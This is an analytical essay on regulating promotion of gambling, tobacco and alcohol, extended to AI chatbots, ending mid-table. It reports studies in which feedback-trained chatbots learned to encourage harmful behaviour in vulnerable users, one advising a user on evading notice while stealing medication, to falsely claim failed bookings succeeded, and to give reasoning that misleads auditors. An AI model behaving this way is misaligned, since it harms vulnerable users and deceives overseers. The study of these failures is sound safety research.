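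The 96 people who opted out reported an average of 9.6 bets each, 23% fewer than the 12.5 reported by the 131 controls. They spent 39% less (113.40 Australian dollars against 185.50) and reported 67% fewer short-term harms. The surveys measured harm with ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt distressed about their betting. People who opted out answered yes an average of 0.25 times per survey, compared with 0.77 for the controls, which is about one fewer yes for every two surveys.

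Philip Newall, a co-author, said in the University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm* that the study was the first real-world demonstration that gambling marketing causes harm. By contrast, he said, the British government had seen little need to regulate marketing in its 2023 white paper because there was no evidence of a causal link.

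The trial's main weakness is that it lost most of its opt-out group, which is not obvious from the final group sizes. The computer had assigned 60% of people to opt out and 40% to the control group, but Rockloff and colleagues then excluded 151 people from the opt-out group because they sent no proof. At least 247 people had started in that group, and fewer than four in ten remained.

Participants who remained in the treatment group had gone through all their betting accounts, unsubscribed from each and sent in the evidence. They may be more organised than other bettors, or keener to cut down. The control group had no such task, so it also kept people who wouldn't have completed it.

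By a rough calculation, the published difference in spending could appear even if opting out had no effect. People who wouldn't send proof would need to have spent about 231 dollars over the fortnight, roughly twice as much as people who would. This assumes that the control group contains the same mix of people as the opt-out group did at the start.

That would be a big gap, and the two final groups were fairly similar in other ways. In the opt-out group, 49% were at moderate risk or already had a gambling problem, compared with 54% of controls. Fewer of the opt-out group bet on races every week (59% against 70%), but more bet weekly on sports (68% against 59%). The published comparison doesn't include each group's spending before the trial. Selection probably explains some of the 39%, but it would have to be strong to explain all of it. Comparing everyone as originally assigned, whether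 or not they gave proof, would have avoided the problem, but it would have measured the effect of asking people to opt out, which is smaller than the effect of opting out.

Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, and all the results are self-reported. Each weakness makes the other worse, because someone who has just unsubscribed from six bookmakers at a researcher's request may feel that they ought to be betting less, and then bet less or just report that they did. Rockloff and colleagues acknowledge that taking part may have given people the idea of taking a break from gambling. The harm questions are probably the most susceptible to this bias, because they are about feelings.

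Recruiting willing people also limits the result, because a law would apply to everyone, including bettors who like the offers and would never opt out. The effect on these bettors might be smaller, because they use offers deliberately, or larger, because they respond to more offers.

The trial also lasted only two weeks. The gap in the number of bets narrowed over that time, but the gaps in spending and harm showed no clear change. The trial covered only sports and race betting, so people may have moved money to slot machines or lotteries. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. However, some of the opt-out group probably still received offers from accounts they had forgotten or from affiliates, which are outside firms paid to promote bookmakers. That would make the measured effect too small.

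McGrane's study and Rockloff's both rely on what bettors reported, but their other flaws differ. McGrane's World Cup comparison depended on which matches a channel showed. Rockloff's Australian trial lost participants who failed to send a screenshot, and its participants, unlike the men in McGrane's study, knew what was being studied. Since the two results agree with each other and with the long-term surveys, it is reasonable to believe that promotion causes some extra consumption. The figures of 16% and 39% are much less certain, and neither can be assumed to hold for another product or country without new evidence.

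### What exposure means for a chatbot

For an AI system, a regulator can break exposure into parts. Let *V* be the number of conversations (or posts read), *r* the share that contain harmful promotion, and *e* the average change in the chance that the person then does the harmful thing. The expected number of extra harmful acts is

*H* = *V* × *r* × *e*

Suppose, with invented figures, that betting comes up in 10 million of a chatbot's conversations each month. If the chatbot encourages the user to bet in 1% of them, and each of those conversations raises the chance of a bet by 2 percentage points, the chatbot causes 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2,000 extra bets a month.

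Errors in the three numbers also multiply, so if each could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be 27 times too high or too low. Multiplying averages gives too low a total if the people who talk to the chatbot most are also the easiest to persuade.

The tests in the previous section measured *r*, the rate of harmful output, and the company knows *V*. Most of what researchers know about *e*, the effect of exposure on behaviour, comes from persuasion experiments, nearly all of which concern opinions.

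### When people sit down to be persuaded

A single conversation can have a large effect on opinion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people in Britain to discuss a policy with either an AI model or a human. The humans included champion debaters, who had weeks to prepare and could win cash prizes. In the first two experiments, the models moved opinion by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The debaters moved it by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after about eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had outperformed them.

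The models also changed what people did, at least in a small way. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come mainly from quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to the length and speed of a human's replies, the number of claims fell to about 12 and the model did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, which should worry anyone who relies on users to spot bad advice. The role of quantity also suggests that figures from these long, dense conversations don't apply to a passing remark such as "you've earned a drink tonight".

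Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

### When people use a chatbot as they please

People don't usually open a chatbot for a 14-minute debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and had 3,160 people in three American states use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally over the next eight weeks. Another group used an ordinary version for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the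 subject.

Velez and colleagues estimated how much each treatment would change a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. The eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

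This was partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had picked a topic that fits easily into talk about work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the argument, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested some economic topics for discussion. Even then, 40% never came across it.

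Rarity is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimated that even among people who did encounter the argument, the effect was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments, but they didn't change their minds any more than others did. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

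Anyone writing a rule on AI content can use this experiment to correct estimates that multiply the effect of one persuasive conversation by the number of users. But the experiment probably understates one danger of engagement rewards, because its chatbot argued against what people already thought. Training a model to please users encourages it to agree with them instead. For example, a user who asks which team to back tonight is already considering a bet, so the chatbot only has to go along with the idea.

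Velez and colleagues had the chatbot answer messages from the covert conversations again, this time under the openly persuasive instructions. An open-source reward model scored these replies clearly lower than the covert ones. Users of the covert version also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. An engagement reward would therefore tend to discourage a chatbot from arguing with its users about politics, but it would not discourage one from telling a user that another bet is a good idea when the user wants to hear that.

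### When harmful replies and harm come apart

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) comes closer to the behaviour that matters here. It reports nine experiments by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. One version of the model had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another had the hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive. A control group instead read cards that argued for one side.

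The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. In the policy conversations, at least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version without those instructions. But on most measures the two versions changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, though this is only a correlation, and the model may have used these tactics when it was already failing to persuade.

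The number of manipulative replies and their effect on people can change separately. A developer could cut the number by two thirds and leave people just as persuaded, or remove a few especially effective replies and do a lot of good. A regulator who only counts harmful replies can't tell how much their effect has changed.

Akbulut and colleagues also measured whether people who already leaned towards the model's position moved further towards it, as we might expect with a chatbot that agrees with its user. In the policy and investment experiments, both versions of the model strengthened such views more than the cards did. In the health experiments, the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened them less than the cards did, perhaps because of Gemini's safeguards on medical topics. Results also differed considerably between countries, especially between India and the other two,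 so a figure for investments in Britain is a poor substitute for one on alcohol in India.

The investment experiments gave participants a choice a little like a bet. They could keep a bonus of about a dollar or stake some of it on their chosen mix of funds, believing the stake might double or halve. Those who had talked to either version of the model were more likely to stake money than those who had read the cards. But participants could choose a cautious mix, so staking money reflects willingness to act on a choice more than appetite for risk.

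### What happens after the first bet

These AI experiments measured opinions, stated preferences and one-off choices about small sums. None measured smoking, drinking or real betting, and the participants had no addiction that the model could worsen. Opinions may also be the wrong thing to measure. Many smokers firmly believe that smoking is bad for them, and a chatbot could lead one of them to return to a packet a day without changing that belief.

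The two gambling studies recorded betting for only two weeks, and McGrane and colleagues excluded men who reported a history of gambling problems, to avoid harming them. Neither study can show whether a bet prompted by an advertisement leads to another the next day.

The formula above counts each prompted act once, but one act can lead to others. Suppose each bet leads on average to *q* further bets, and each of those to *q* more. If *q* is below 1, one prompted bet then produces 1/(1 − *q*) bets in total. The total is about 1.1 when *q* is 0.1, so the correction hardly matters, but it is 10 when *q* is 0.9. An occasional bettor may be near the first figure and someone with a gambling addiction near the second. The same sentence from a chatbot could therefore do about nine times as much harm to the person with the addiction, even if it were equally persuasive to both.

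## Protecting the people most likely to be harmed

Promotion harms some people far more than others, so a rule that lowers average exposure may do little for users who are especially vulnerable because of their age, addiction, distress or readiness to be persuaded. Advertising rules have mostly protected children, who are easy to define. Vulnerable adults are harder to identify, and the companies that can identify them often profit from them.

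### Cigarettes in magazines

In November 1998 the largest American cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, which wanted compensation for the cost of treating smokers. Besides paying the states, the companies agreed not to target people under 18, "directly or indirectly". The agreement also bans cartoon characters, most outdoor advertising, branded caps and T-shirts, and free samples anywhere that admits minors. Companies can't use a cigarette brand to sponsor team sports such as football and basketball.

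The Master Settlement Agreement still allowed cigarette advertising in magazines. *The Master Settlement Agreement with the Tobacco Industry and Cigarette Advertising in Magazines* (King and Siegel, 2001) tracked advertising spending for 15 cigarette brands in 38 magazines from 1995 to 2000. It counted a magazine as youth-oriented if at least 15% of its readers, or at least 2 million of them, were aged 12 to 17. In those magazines, inflation-adjusted spending on the brands popular with teenagers was $58.5 million in 1998, $67.4 million in 1999 and $59.6 million in 2000. In 2000, advertisements for these brands reached more than 80% of young Americans an average of 17 times each.

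King and Siegel had no comparison group, so they couldn't show what the companies would have spent without the agreement. But a promise not to target young people should have reduced the advertising young people saw, and in magazines it evidently didn't.

Part of the trouble is that "targeting" seems to require intent. A company can truthfully say it wants to reach smokers in their twenties, even though teenagers read the same magazines. California sued R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, over this. In 2004 a state appeal court upheld a finding that the company had indirectly targeted young people, partly because its advertisements reached teenagers about as often as the young adults it was aiming for. This precedent for using exposure as evidence of targeting is useful for AI, where there may be no marketing plan to examine.

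### What a percentage limit lets through

Alcohol codes limit the share of young people in an audience, which avoids the question of intention. In 2011 the trade bodies for American beer and spirits set their limit at 28.4%, roughly the share of Americans under 21 in the 2010 census. Brewers and distillers could therefore advertise to any audience that was no younger than the country as a whole.

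Suppose that 5 million people watch a football match and 28% of them are under 21. The match passes the test, so a beer advertisement shown during it can reach 1.4 million young people. A comedy with 200,000 viewers, 40% of them under 21, fails the test, although an advertisement there would reach only 80,000 young people, less than a seventeenth as many.

Britain's limit of 25% is lower, but it counts only under-18s, who make up about a fifth of the population. An audience just under the limit has about 1.25 times as many children as a random sample of the public (25 divided by 20) and about 0.94 times as many adults (75 divided by 80). An advertiser can therefore comply with the rule even when a child is about a third more likely than an adult to see the advertisement.

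King and Siegel classed a magazine as a youth magazine if either the share or the number of its young readers was high enough. A regulator could similarly cap the total number of children an advertisement reaches across all the places where it runs. This would be an easy improvement on a percentage limit, and it would also work for a chatbot, which a percentage limit doesn't.

### Betting offers to people who are losing

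A betting company knows much more about its customers than a magazine does about its readers, because it can see every deposit, loss and late-night bet. Heavy losses can be a sign that a customer is addicted, but they can also make that customer very profitable.

Lee Gibson lost about £1.5 million on Betfair's betting exchange between 2009 and 2019. The company's VIP team managed his account for much of that time, according to *Gaming Industry Does Not Owe General Duty of Care to Customers*, a summary by the law firm Cooley of the case he later brought. The High Court rejected all of his claims. According to Clifford Chance (2025), another law firm, Gibson had a gambling disorder from at least 2015, but the court found that Betfair neither knew this nor ought to have known it. Gibson had hidden his disorder and given Betfair financial information suggesting that he could afford his losses.

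In November 2026 the High Court also dismissed negligence claims against Betfair brought by the widow of Luke Ashton, a gambling addict who died by suicide. According to the lawyer Bethan Lloyd, the ruling mainly narrows when a company can be held to have known about a customer's disorder (reported in Evans, 2026, *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*). If liability depends on that knowledge, companies have little incentive to look closely for signs of a disorder.

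A man known in court as RTM, who described himself as a recovering gambling addict, sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its use of his data and its marketing to him between 2017 and 2019. The marketing included emails about twice a day, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). Data protection law required his consent, and RTM had taken deliberate steps that indicated it. But in January 2025 the High Court ruled that his consent was invalid because his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely.

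The ruling would have strongly protected vulnerable adults, but the Court of Appeal overturned it in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* on 21 April 2026. A company must show that the customer did something that signified agreement, and that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. These tests are objective, so the company doesn't have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and the customer's vulnerability is not relevant to whether he consented.

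Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had both argued that a company's knowledge of a customer's gambling problem was relevant to consent. The Court of Appeal rejected even this, so for now consent law gives an addicted customer no more protection than any other customer. The case will go back to the High Court on the remaining issues, and RTM could still win. *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, says some of the court's side remarks may have opened up another line of argument.

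The British gambling rule that sets every marketing option to "no" by default took effect on 1 May 2025. It had been due in January, but the Gambling Commission announced a delay in *Update and implementation extension to upcoming SR Code*, partly because companies feared the wording would force them to deny service to customers who hadn't yet chosen. The rule covers existing customers as well as new ones, and ends the "soft opt-in", which let companies market to existing customers who had not objected.

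The law firm Wiggin notes that the final rule leaves out lotteries, land-based operators, post and push notifications, which were all in the Commission's original proposal. The rule also doesn't require customers to agree separately to bonuses, according to Keystone Law's *Direct marketing changes for remote gambling operators*. Someone who agrees to emails about betting could still get free-bet offers by email.

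An off-by-default rule mainly helps people who are willing to go without offers, like the volunteers in the Australian opt-out trial. Someone chasing losses may be among the first to say yes to a free bet. Britain separately bars companies from targeting direct marketing at customers who show strong indicators of risk, according to the law firm Harris Hagan. This can protect someone who has agreed to receive offers, but only if the company recognises the risk, which didn't happen in Gibson's case.

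### Targeting that nobody asked for

In all of these cases, people at a company decided whom to reach. Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that training an AI model on user feedback can lead it to target certain users without anyone deciding that it should.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, as a therapy chatbot for people with problems such as drinking, smoking and gambling. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Some of the users were "gameable", meaning the chatbot could get good ratings from them by harmful means. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, much as a commercial chatbot may remember earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

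Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It had not been instructed to treat the two groups differently. In one simulated conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards said she was thinking of taking medication from her pharmacy and selling it to pay for more cards. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

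It may seem strange that such a small group could have so much influence on training. A simple calculation helps to explain it. Let *p* be the chance that a user is gameable, *g* the rating points that the chatbot gains by encouraging a gameable user, and *l* the points that it loses by encouraging anyone else. Encouragement raises the average rating when

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*

If the chatbot knows nothing about the user and *p* is 2%, the gain has to be more than 49 times the loss. As an invented example, suppose a certain phrase appears in the notes of 90% of gameable users and 5% of the others. Among users with that phrase, 27% are gameable, so the gain has to be only about 2.7 times the loss. The notes in this experiment distinguished gameable users more clearly than that, so targeting them was worthwhile for the chatbot even when they were rare.

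The training method probably contributed too. In each round, Williams and colleagues trained the model only on the highest-rated and lowest-rated sixteenths of the conversations. A few gullible users who gave harmful replies very high ratings could therefore supply a large share of the examples the model was trained to imitate.

Hiding the word "gullible" from the chatbot doesn't solve the problem. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were gameable, and the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.

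In another version, both groups began with identical messages, and the chatbot could tell them apart only as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. So targeting can also hurt people outside the group that rewards it.

### Safeguards that helped only in part

Williams and colleagues tried two main ways of preventing the harm. One was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up to 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's results on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was.

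The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The team tried four versions of this filter:

- The filter used a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour.
- It used a written set of principles instead.
- It scored harm from 1 to 5, and the team removed anything above 2.
- The team kept the conversations that the filter rejected and used them as examples of what not to do.

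Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and some of the versions' advantages disappeared when they were combined. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the model still learned to be harmful from borderline ones that passed.

In another case, a chatbot's tool for booking flights, hotels and events always failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted this. Without a filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. With a filter, it learned to talk users out of the booking instead of lying, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter missed much of this behaviour, even though its instructions said that users couldn't see the error. Similarly, a rule requiring companies to filter out obvious encouragement to bet might lead to encouragement that is harder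 to spot.

Checking the finished model is difficult for the same reason. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained therapy model scored no worse than the original on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, which didn't include the kind of user it had learned to exploit. When trained models were made to write out their reasoning before replying, they usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, so an auditor who relied on that reasoning could be misled.

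### When a larger model is safer

A more capable model might resist this kind of training. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers usually counted to measure a model's size. They adapted three settings from the earlier study and made half the users in each gameable.

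In the therapy setting, users had an existing problem, and the notes showed which of them were easily persuaded. In the general advice setting, people asked an ordinary chatbot whether to start something harmful, such as smoking. There were no notes, but gameable users wrote as if they wanted approval. In the political setting, gameable users sounded set in their views, and the harmful behaviour was agreeing with them.

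The models wrote five replies to each of 600 messages, and training made the better-rated replies more likely. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the ratings by predicting how satisfied each user would be. A different model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how strongly each reply encouraged the harmful behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 10. The main measure was the gap

gap = (average score with gameable users) − (average score with other users)

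A model that encouraged everyone equally would have a gap of zero, however harmful it was. Eshuijs and colleagues recorded each model's largest gap during training, then compared how the models ranked by gap with how they ranked by size. A correlation of +1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

| Setting | How gameable users could be recognised | Correlation between size and gap |
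|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Notes on their character | −0.84 |
| General advice | A message seeking approval | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Fixed opinions in the message | +0.72 |

Larger models were therefore safer as therapists but more exploitative as general advisers. The first two results remain when any one model is left out, but the sample has only 11 models from a few families, and they differ in more than size. The political result is weaker, and leaving out a single model can reduce the correlation to 0.12.

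In one example from the general advice setting, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asked whether to start smoking to stay thin. The chatbot called the idea smart and replied, "I think you'd be a fool not to try". A tired 31-year-old parent, whose friend had suggested smoking as a way to relax, got advice about healthier ways to handle stress. But the parent had asked for healthy alternatives, so the two replies don't isolate the effect of seeking approval. The averages over many conversations are better evidence of that effect.

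### Why the result reversed

The therapy and general advice settings are similar in many ways, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to find out what caused the reversal. They kept each change when they made the next one.

The researchers first told the chatbot that it was a therapist. This alone removed the clear tendency for larger models to do worse. Next they added notes describing some users as vulnerable and easily influenced, which moved the correlation slightly towards the therapy result, but the effect was unreliable. The correlation came close to the one in the therapy setting only after they also drew all the users' messages from the same pool, so that gameable users no longer stood out by their writing style.

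This is probably because larger models are better at picking up both kinds of cue. A therapist's role and an explicit warning about the user make them more cautious, while an approval-seeking tone signals which reply will get a good rating. The experiment's changes were cumulative, so they might have had different effects in another order. The experiment also left out one difference between the settings, since therapy users already had a problem while the others were thinking of starting.

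Size alone doesn't protect a model. Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models that had no prior safety training, and in the therapy setting both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. Safety training makes harmful replies rare, and their method can reinforce only replies that the model writes. Williams and colleagues used an earlier method that selects extreme ratings from a large pool, which makes an unusual harmful reply more likely to be reinforced. This may be partly why they found the problem even in a 27-billion-parameter model.

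A company that wants to know how an engagement reward will change a model has to test it after training, in the role it will have, because tests done beforehand aren't reliable. Three Qwen models had a gap of zero in the therapy setting before training, but afterwards the 4-billion-parameter model was worse than the two smaller ones. Most standard safety tests didn't predict the outcome either. A sycophancy test predicted it very well for general advice, with a correlation of −0.87 between safer scores and the gap, but not for therapy.

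### How far to trust simulated users

Both studies use a language model to guess how people would rate a reply. The instructions given to that model already contain part of the result. They might include, for example, that the user wants to drink and is looking for an excuse. The experiments show what training does if some users rate replies this way, but not how many real users do. Training a chatbot on real addicts to find out would be hard to justify. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, which is a good answer given their 2% result.

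The guesses are also rough. When Eshuijs and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 predict the same users' ratings, it came within one point of the original rating only 12% of the time. The two models agreed much more often on how harmful a reply was, scoring within one point of each other 82% of the time. Three human raters, all researchers on the study, ranked replies much as the judge did, but they found replies in the general advice setting more harmful, with an average score of 3.3 out of 5 compared with the judge's 2.5. The study's comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than its estimates of how harmful the replies were.

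In the therapy and general advice settings, simulated users gave higher ratings to replies that asked them questions. This gives a model a harmless way to please people. For example, it can ask a smoker what brings on the craving without recommending a cigarette. Real users of Meta's chatbots seem to reward questions less than simulated users do, so this safe way of earning good ratings may work less well than these experiments suggest.

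The models were also small and, by late 2026, old, so the correlations of −0.84 and +0.81 may not hold for the largest commercial chatbots.

### The same signal can protect or exploit

A company can use the same information to protect someone or exploit them. When a gambling company's records show that a customer has lost heavily, it can have either its safer-gambling team or a VIP manager call them. Similarly, when a user seeks approval, a chatbot can respond carefully or just give the approval.

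A betting company can at least have one department identify people at risk and forbid the marketing department from contacting them. This separation is harder with a chatbot, because the model that recognises a vulnerable user also writes the reply, and an engagement reward pushes it towards whatever that user rates highly. Deleting the notes on vulnerability wouldn't be enough, since a model can pick out users by something as irrelevant as a favourite colour. It would also remove information that the larger models in the therapy setting may have used to be more careful.

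A more promising arrangement is a separate detector that can block or replace a reply and isn't trained on users' ratings. In the earlier invented example, 2% of users are vulnerable, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, so only 27% of the people it flags are vulnerable. That many mistakes would be acceptable if the only consequence is that the chatbot won't encourage flagged users to bet, but not if the company closes their accounts. Companies could also avoid classifying users by protecting everyone in certain kinds of conversation, as OpenAI does by keeping advertisements out of sensitive ones.

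Age checks can't replace these measures. The pharmacist in the simulation was 36 and the aspiring fashion model was 23, so both would have passed, as would Gibson and RTM. An adult's vulnerability can also change within weeks, for example after a divorce or a relapse. Age checks are still worth having for children, but a company that relies on them alone will treat every adult as equally able to resist.

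A ban on "targeting" vulnerable adults would work badly if it required proof of intent, because a developer can produce a model that targets them without meaning to. The R.J. Reynolds case suggests judging by results instead. For a chatbot, the regulator could compare the rate of harmful replies to vulnerable users with the rate for everyone else, much like the gap that Eshuijs and colleagues measured. An overall average would hide the problem. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a chatbot encourages harm in 60% of their conversations but in no one else's, the overall rate is 1.2%, assuming everyone uses it equally. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain no harmful replies about 30% of the time, so an audit needs to include more vulnerable users than a random sample would.

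## Choosing between a partial restriction and a full ban

Because vulnerable users are hard to identify, a regulator may prefer to restrict promotion for everyone. The restriction could cover a few channels, such as television, or nearly all of them. A partial restriction is usually easier to pass, and it leaves companies some way to reach adult customers. But many tobacco researchers think partial restrictions achieve almost nothing, because companies advertise elsewhere instead.

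### Why closing one medium may do little

The argument for a full ban starts from diminishing returns. Saffer (2003), in *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption*, explains that sales rise with advertising, but each extra advertisement adds less, until more advertising adds nothing. Tobacco and alcohol companies may well be close to that point. They compete more through advertising than through price, and spend about 6% to 9% of their sales revenue on it, compared with about 3% for the average American firm.

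If a government bans cigarette advertising on television, companies can move their television budgets to magazines and billboards. Advertising works less well there because those media already carry many cigarette advertisements, but the companies can make up the difference by spending more. Each further ban makes this harder. Once the government has banned cigarette advertising in nearly all media, the few that remain are so saturated that extra spending has very little effect.

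A simple model shows how the company's loss grows. Suppose there are seven equally good media, and the sales from advertising in each are proportional to the square root of what the company spends there, so doubling the sales takes four times the money. A company with budget *B* and *k* open media does best to split the money equally. Its total sales from advertising are then proportional to

*k* × √(*B*/*k*) = √(*kB*)

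| Media closed | Effect left with the same budget | Budget needed to restore the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 1.2 times the original |
| 2 | 85% | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 65% | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 53% | 3.5 times |
| 6 | 38% | 7 times |
| 7 | 0% | No budget is enough |

The first closure removes 7% of the sales that advertising originally produced, and the last removes 38%. If advertising accounts for a tenth of all cigarette sales, closing one medium reduces smoking by about 0.7% and closing five reduces it by about 4.7%. A change in cigarette prices could easily hide a fall of 0.7%. In this model, then, bans don't suddenly start to work at a particular number of closures, and a partial ban has an effect that a study comparing countries would probably miss.

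### The evidence from 22 countries

*Tobacco Advertising* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 1999) is the best-known test of this argument. It used data from 1970 to 1992 for 22 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For each country and year, Saffer and Chaloupka counted how many of seven media the government had banned from carrying tobacco advertising: television, radio, print, outdoor advertising, cinema, shops and sponsorship. They classed up to two bans as a weak policy, three or four as limited, and five or more as comprehensive.

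They estimated that comprehensive bans reduce tobacco consumption by 6.3% and that limited bans have little or no effect. They also predicted that the outdoor advertising ban in the Master Settlement Agreement would have little effect on advertising spending or smoking. In the final version of the study, published in 2000, comprehensive bans reduced tobacco consumption by 5.4% and cigarette consumption by 7.4%, according to the review *Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy* (Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues, 2007).

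Saffer and Chaloupka's finding that comprehensive advertising bans reduce tobacco consumption depends on which years the analysis includes. Blecher (2008), in *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption in developing countries*, explains that over the full period these bans appeared to go with slightly higher consumption, although the estimates were generally too uncertain to mean much. The expected reduction appeared only when Saffer and Chaloupka dropped the years before 1984, arguing that too few countries had comprehensive bans before then. This is reasonable, because an estimate based on a few bans can easily have the wrong sign. But trying a second period after the first didn't show the expected reduction also makes a chance finding more likely.

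The economist Jon Nelson raised more fundamental objections in *Cigarette Demand, Structural Change, and Advertising Bans*, which studied 20 OECD countries from 1970 to 1995. Smoking was falling in many of them while bans were spreading, and two trends can look related even when neither affects the other. Nelson therefore analysed yearly growth rates instead of levels. The analysis also showed that the factors affecting cigarette demand changed around 1985, close to the start of the shorter period in which the earlier study had found its effect.

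Nelson also argued that the fall in the number of smokers may have led to stronger bans, rather than resulted from them, because politicians risked losing fewer votes. After allowing for these problems, Nelson found no effect on consumption, however strict the ban.

Blecher replies that Nelson left out year effects, which would have absorbed changes in attitudes common to all countries and might explain the break in 1985. Nelson's last model showed lower consumption with more bans, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Bans may still reduce consumption, since an effect of 5% is hard to detect with 20 countries.

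*Youth Smoking Prevalence in Developed and Developing Countries* (Nelson, 2003) found that partial and complete advertising bans had little or no effect on young people's smoking in 66 countries. The paper discloses that Nelson had worked as a consultant for a law firm representing the tobacco industry. This is a reason to check the work carefully, but the problem of reverse causation is equally serious whoever points it out.

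Blecher repeated the comparison with 51 countries, 30 of them developing, for 1990 to 2003. In slightly simplified form, the model is

log(*C*ᵢₜ) = αᵢ + γₜ + β₁Limitedᵢₜ + β₂Comprehensiveᵢₜ + β₃log(price) + β₄log(income)

Here *C*ᵢₜ is cigarette consumption per adult in country *i* and year *t*. The term αᵢ accounts for differences between countries that stay the same over time, and γₜ accounts for changes that affect all countries at once. Comprehensive bans reduced consumption by 6.7% overall, very close to the earlier result, and limited bans had no clear effect. In developing countries alone, where the preferred version of the model left out γₜ, limited bans reduced consumption by 13.6% and comprehensive bans by 23.5%.

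The figures for limited bans come from very few cases. Only three of the 51 countries had a limited ban in 1990 and seven in 2002, because governments tended to pass through this stage on the way to a comprehensive ban. Among the 30 developing countries, one had a limited ban in 1990 and none did in 2005. With so few cases, the study can't show that limited bans fail in rich countries or that they work in poor ones. The 23.5% probably also reflects the effects of other policies because, as Blecher points out, governments seldom ban tobacco advertising without also restricting smoking in public or sales to minors.

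Smoking is addictive, so this year's consumption depends heavily on last year's. When Blecher added last year's consumption to the model, the effects of bans mostly disappeared, but so did the effect of price, which other research has repeatedly found. A model that can't detect the effect of price is probably too imprecise to detect the effect of advertising bans.

The wider literature suggests that bans reduce consumption slightly. Quentin and colleagues found 24 studies of how bans affect total consumption. Eighteen reported a fall, but only ten of those falls were statistically significant. If bans did nothing, we would expect about 12 of the 24 to report a fall. However, the studies are far from independent, since 15 of them analysed the same American ban on television and radio advertising.

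Another study by Saffer covered 102 countries. Consumption fell by about 8% in countries with complete bans and 1% in those without, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group. But Saffer couldn't get consistent price or income data for so many countries, so part of that gap may come from higher taxes.

A comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising probably lowers smoking by several percent. The evidence that partial bans achieve nothing is weaker, because it comes mostly from studies of whole countries that didn't detect an effect.

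### Fewer people start, but smokers may not quit

More recent research follows smokers and non-smokers instead of national sales. *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence, initiation and cessation* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 16 studies with about half a million participants.

| Outcome | Pooled result | 95% confidence interval |
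|---|---|---|
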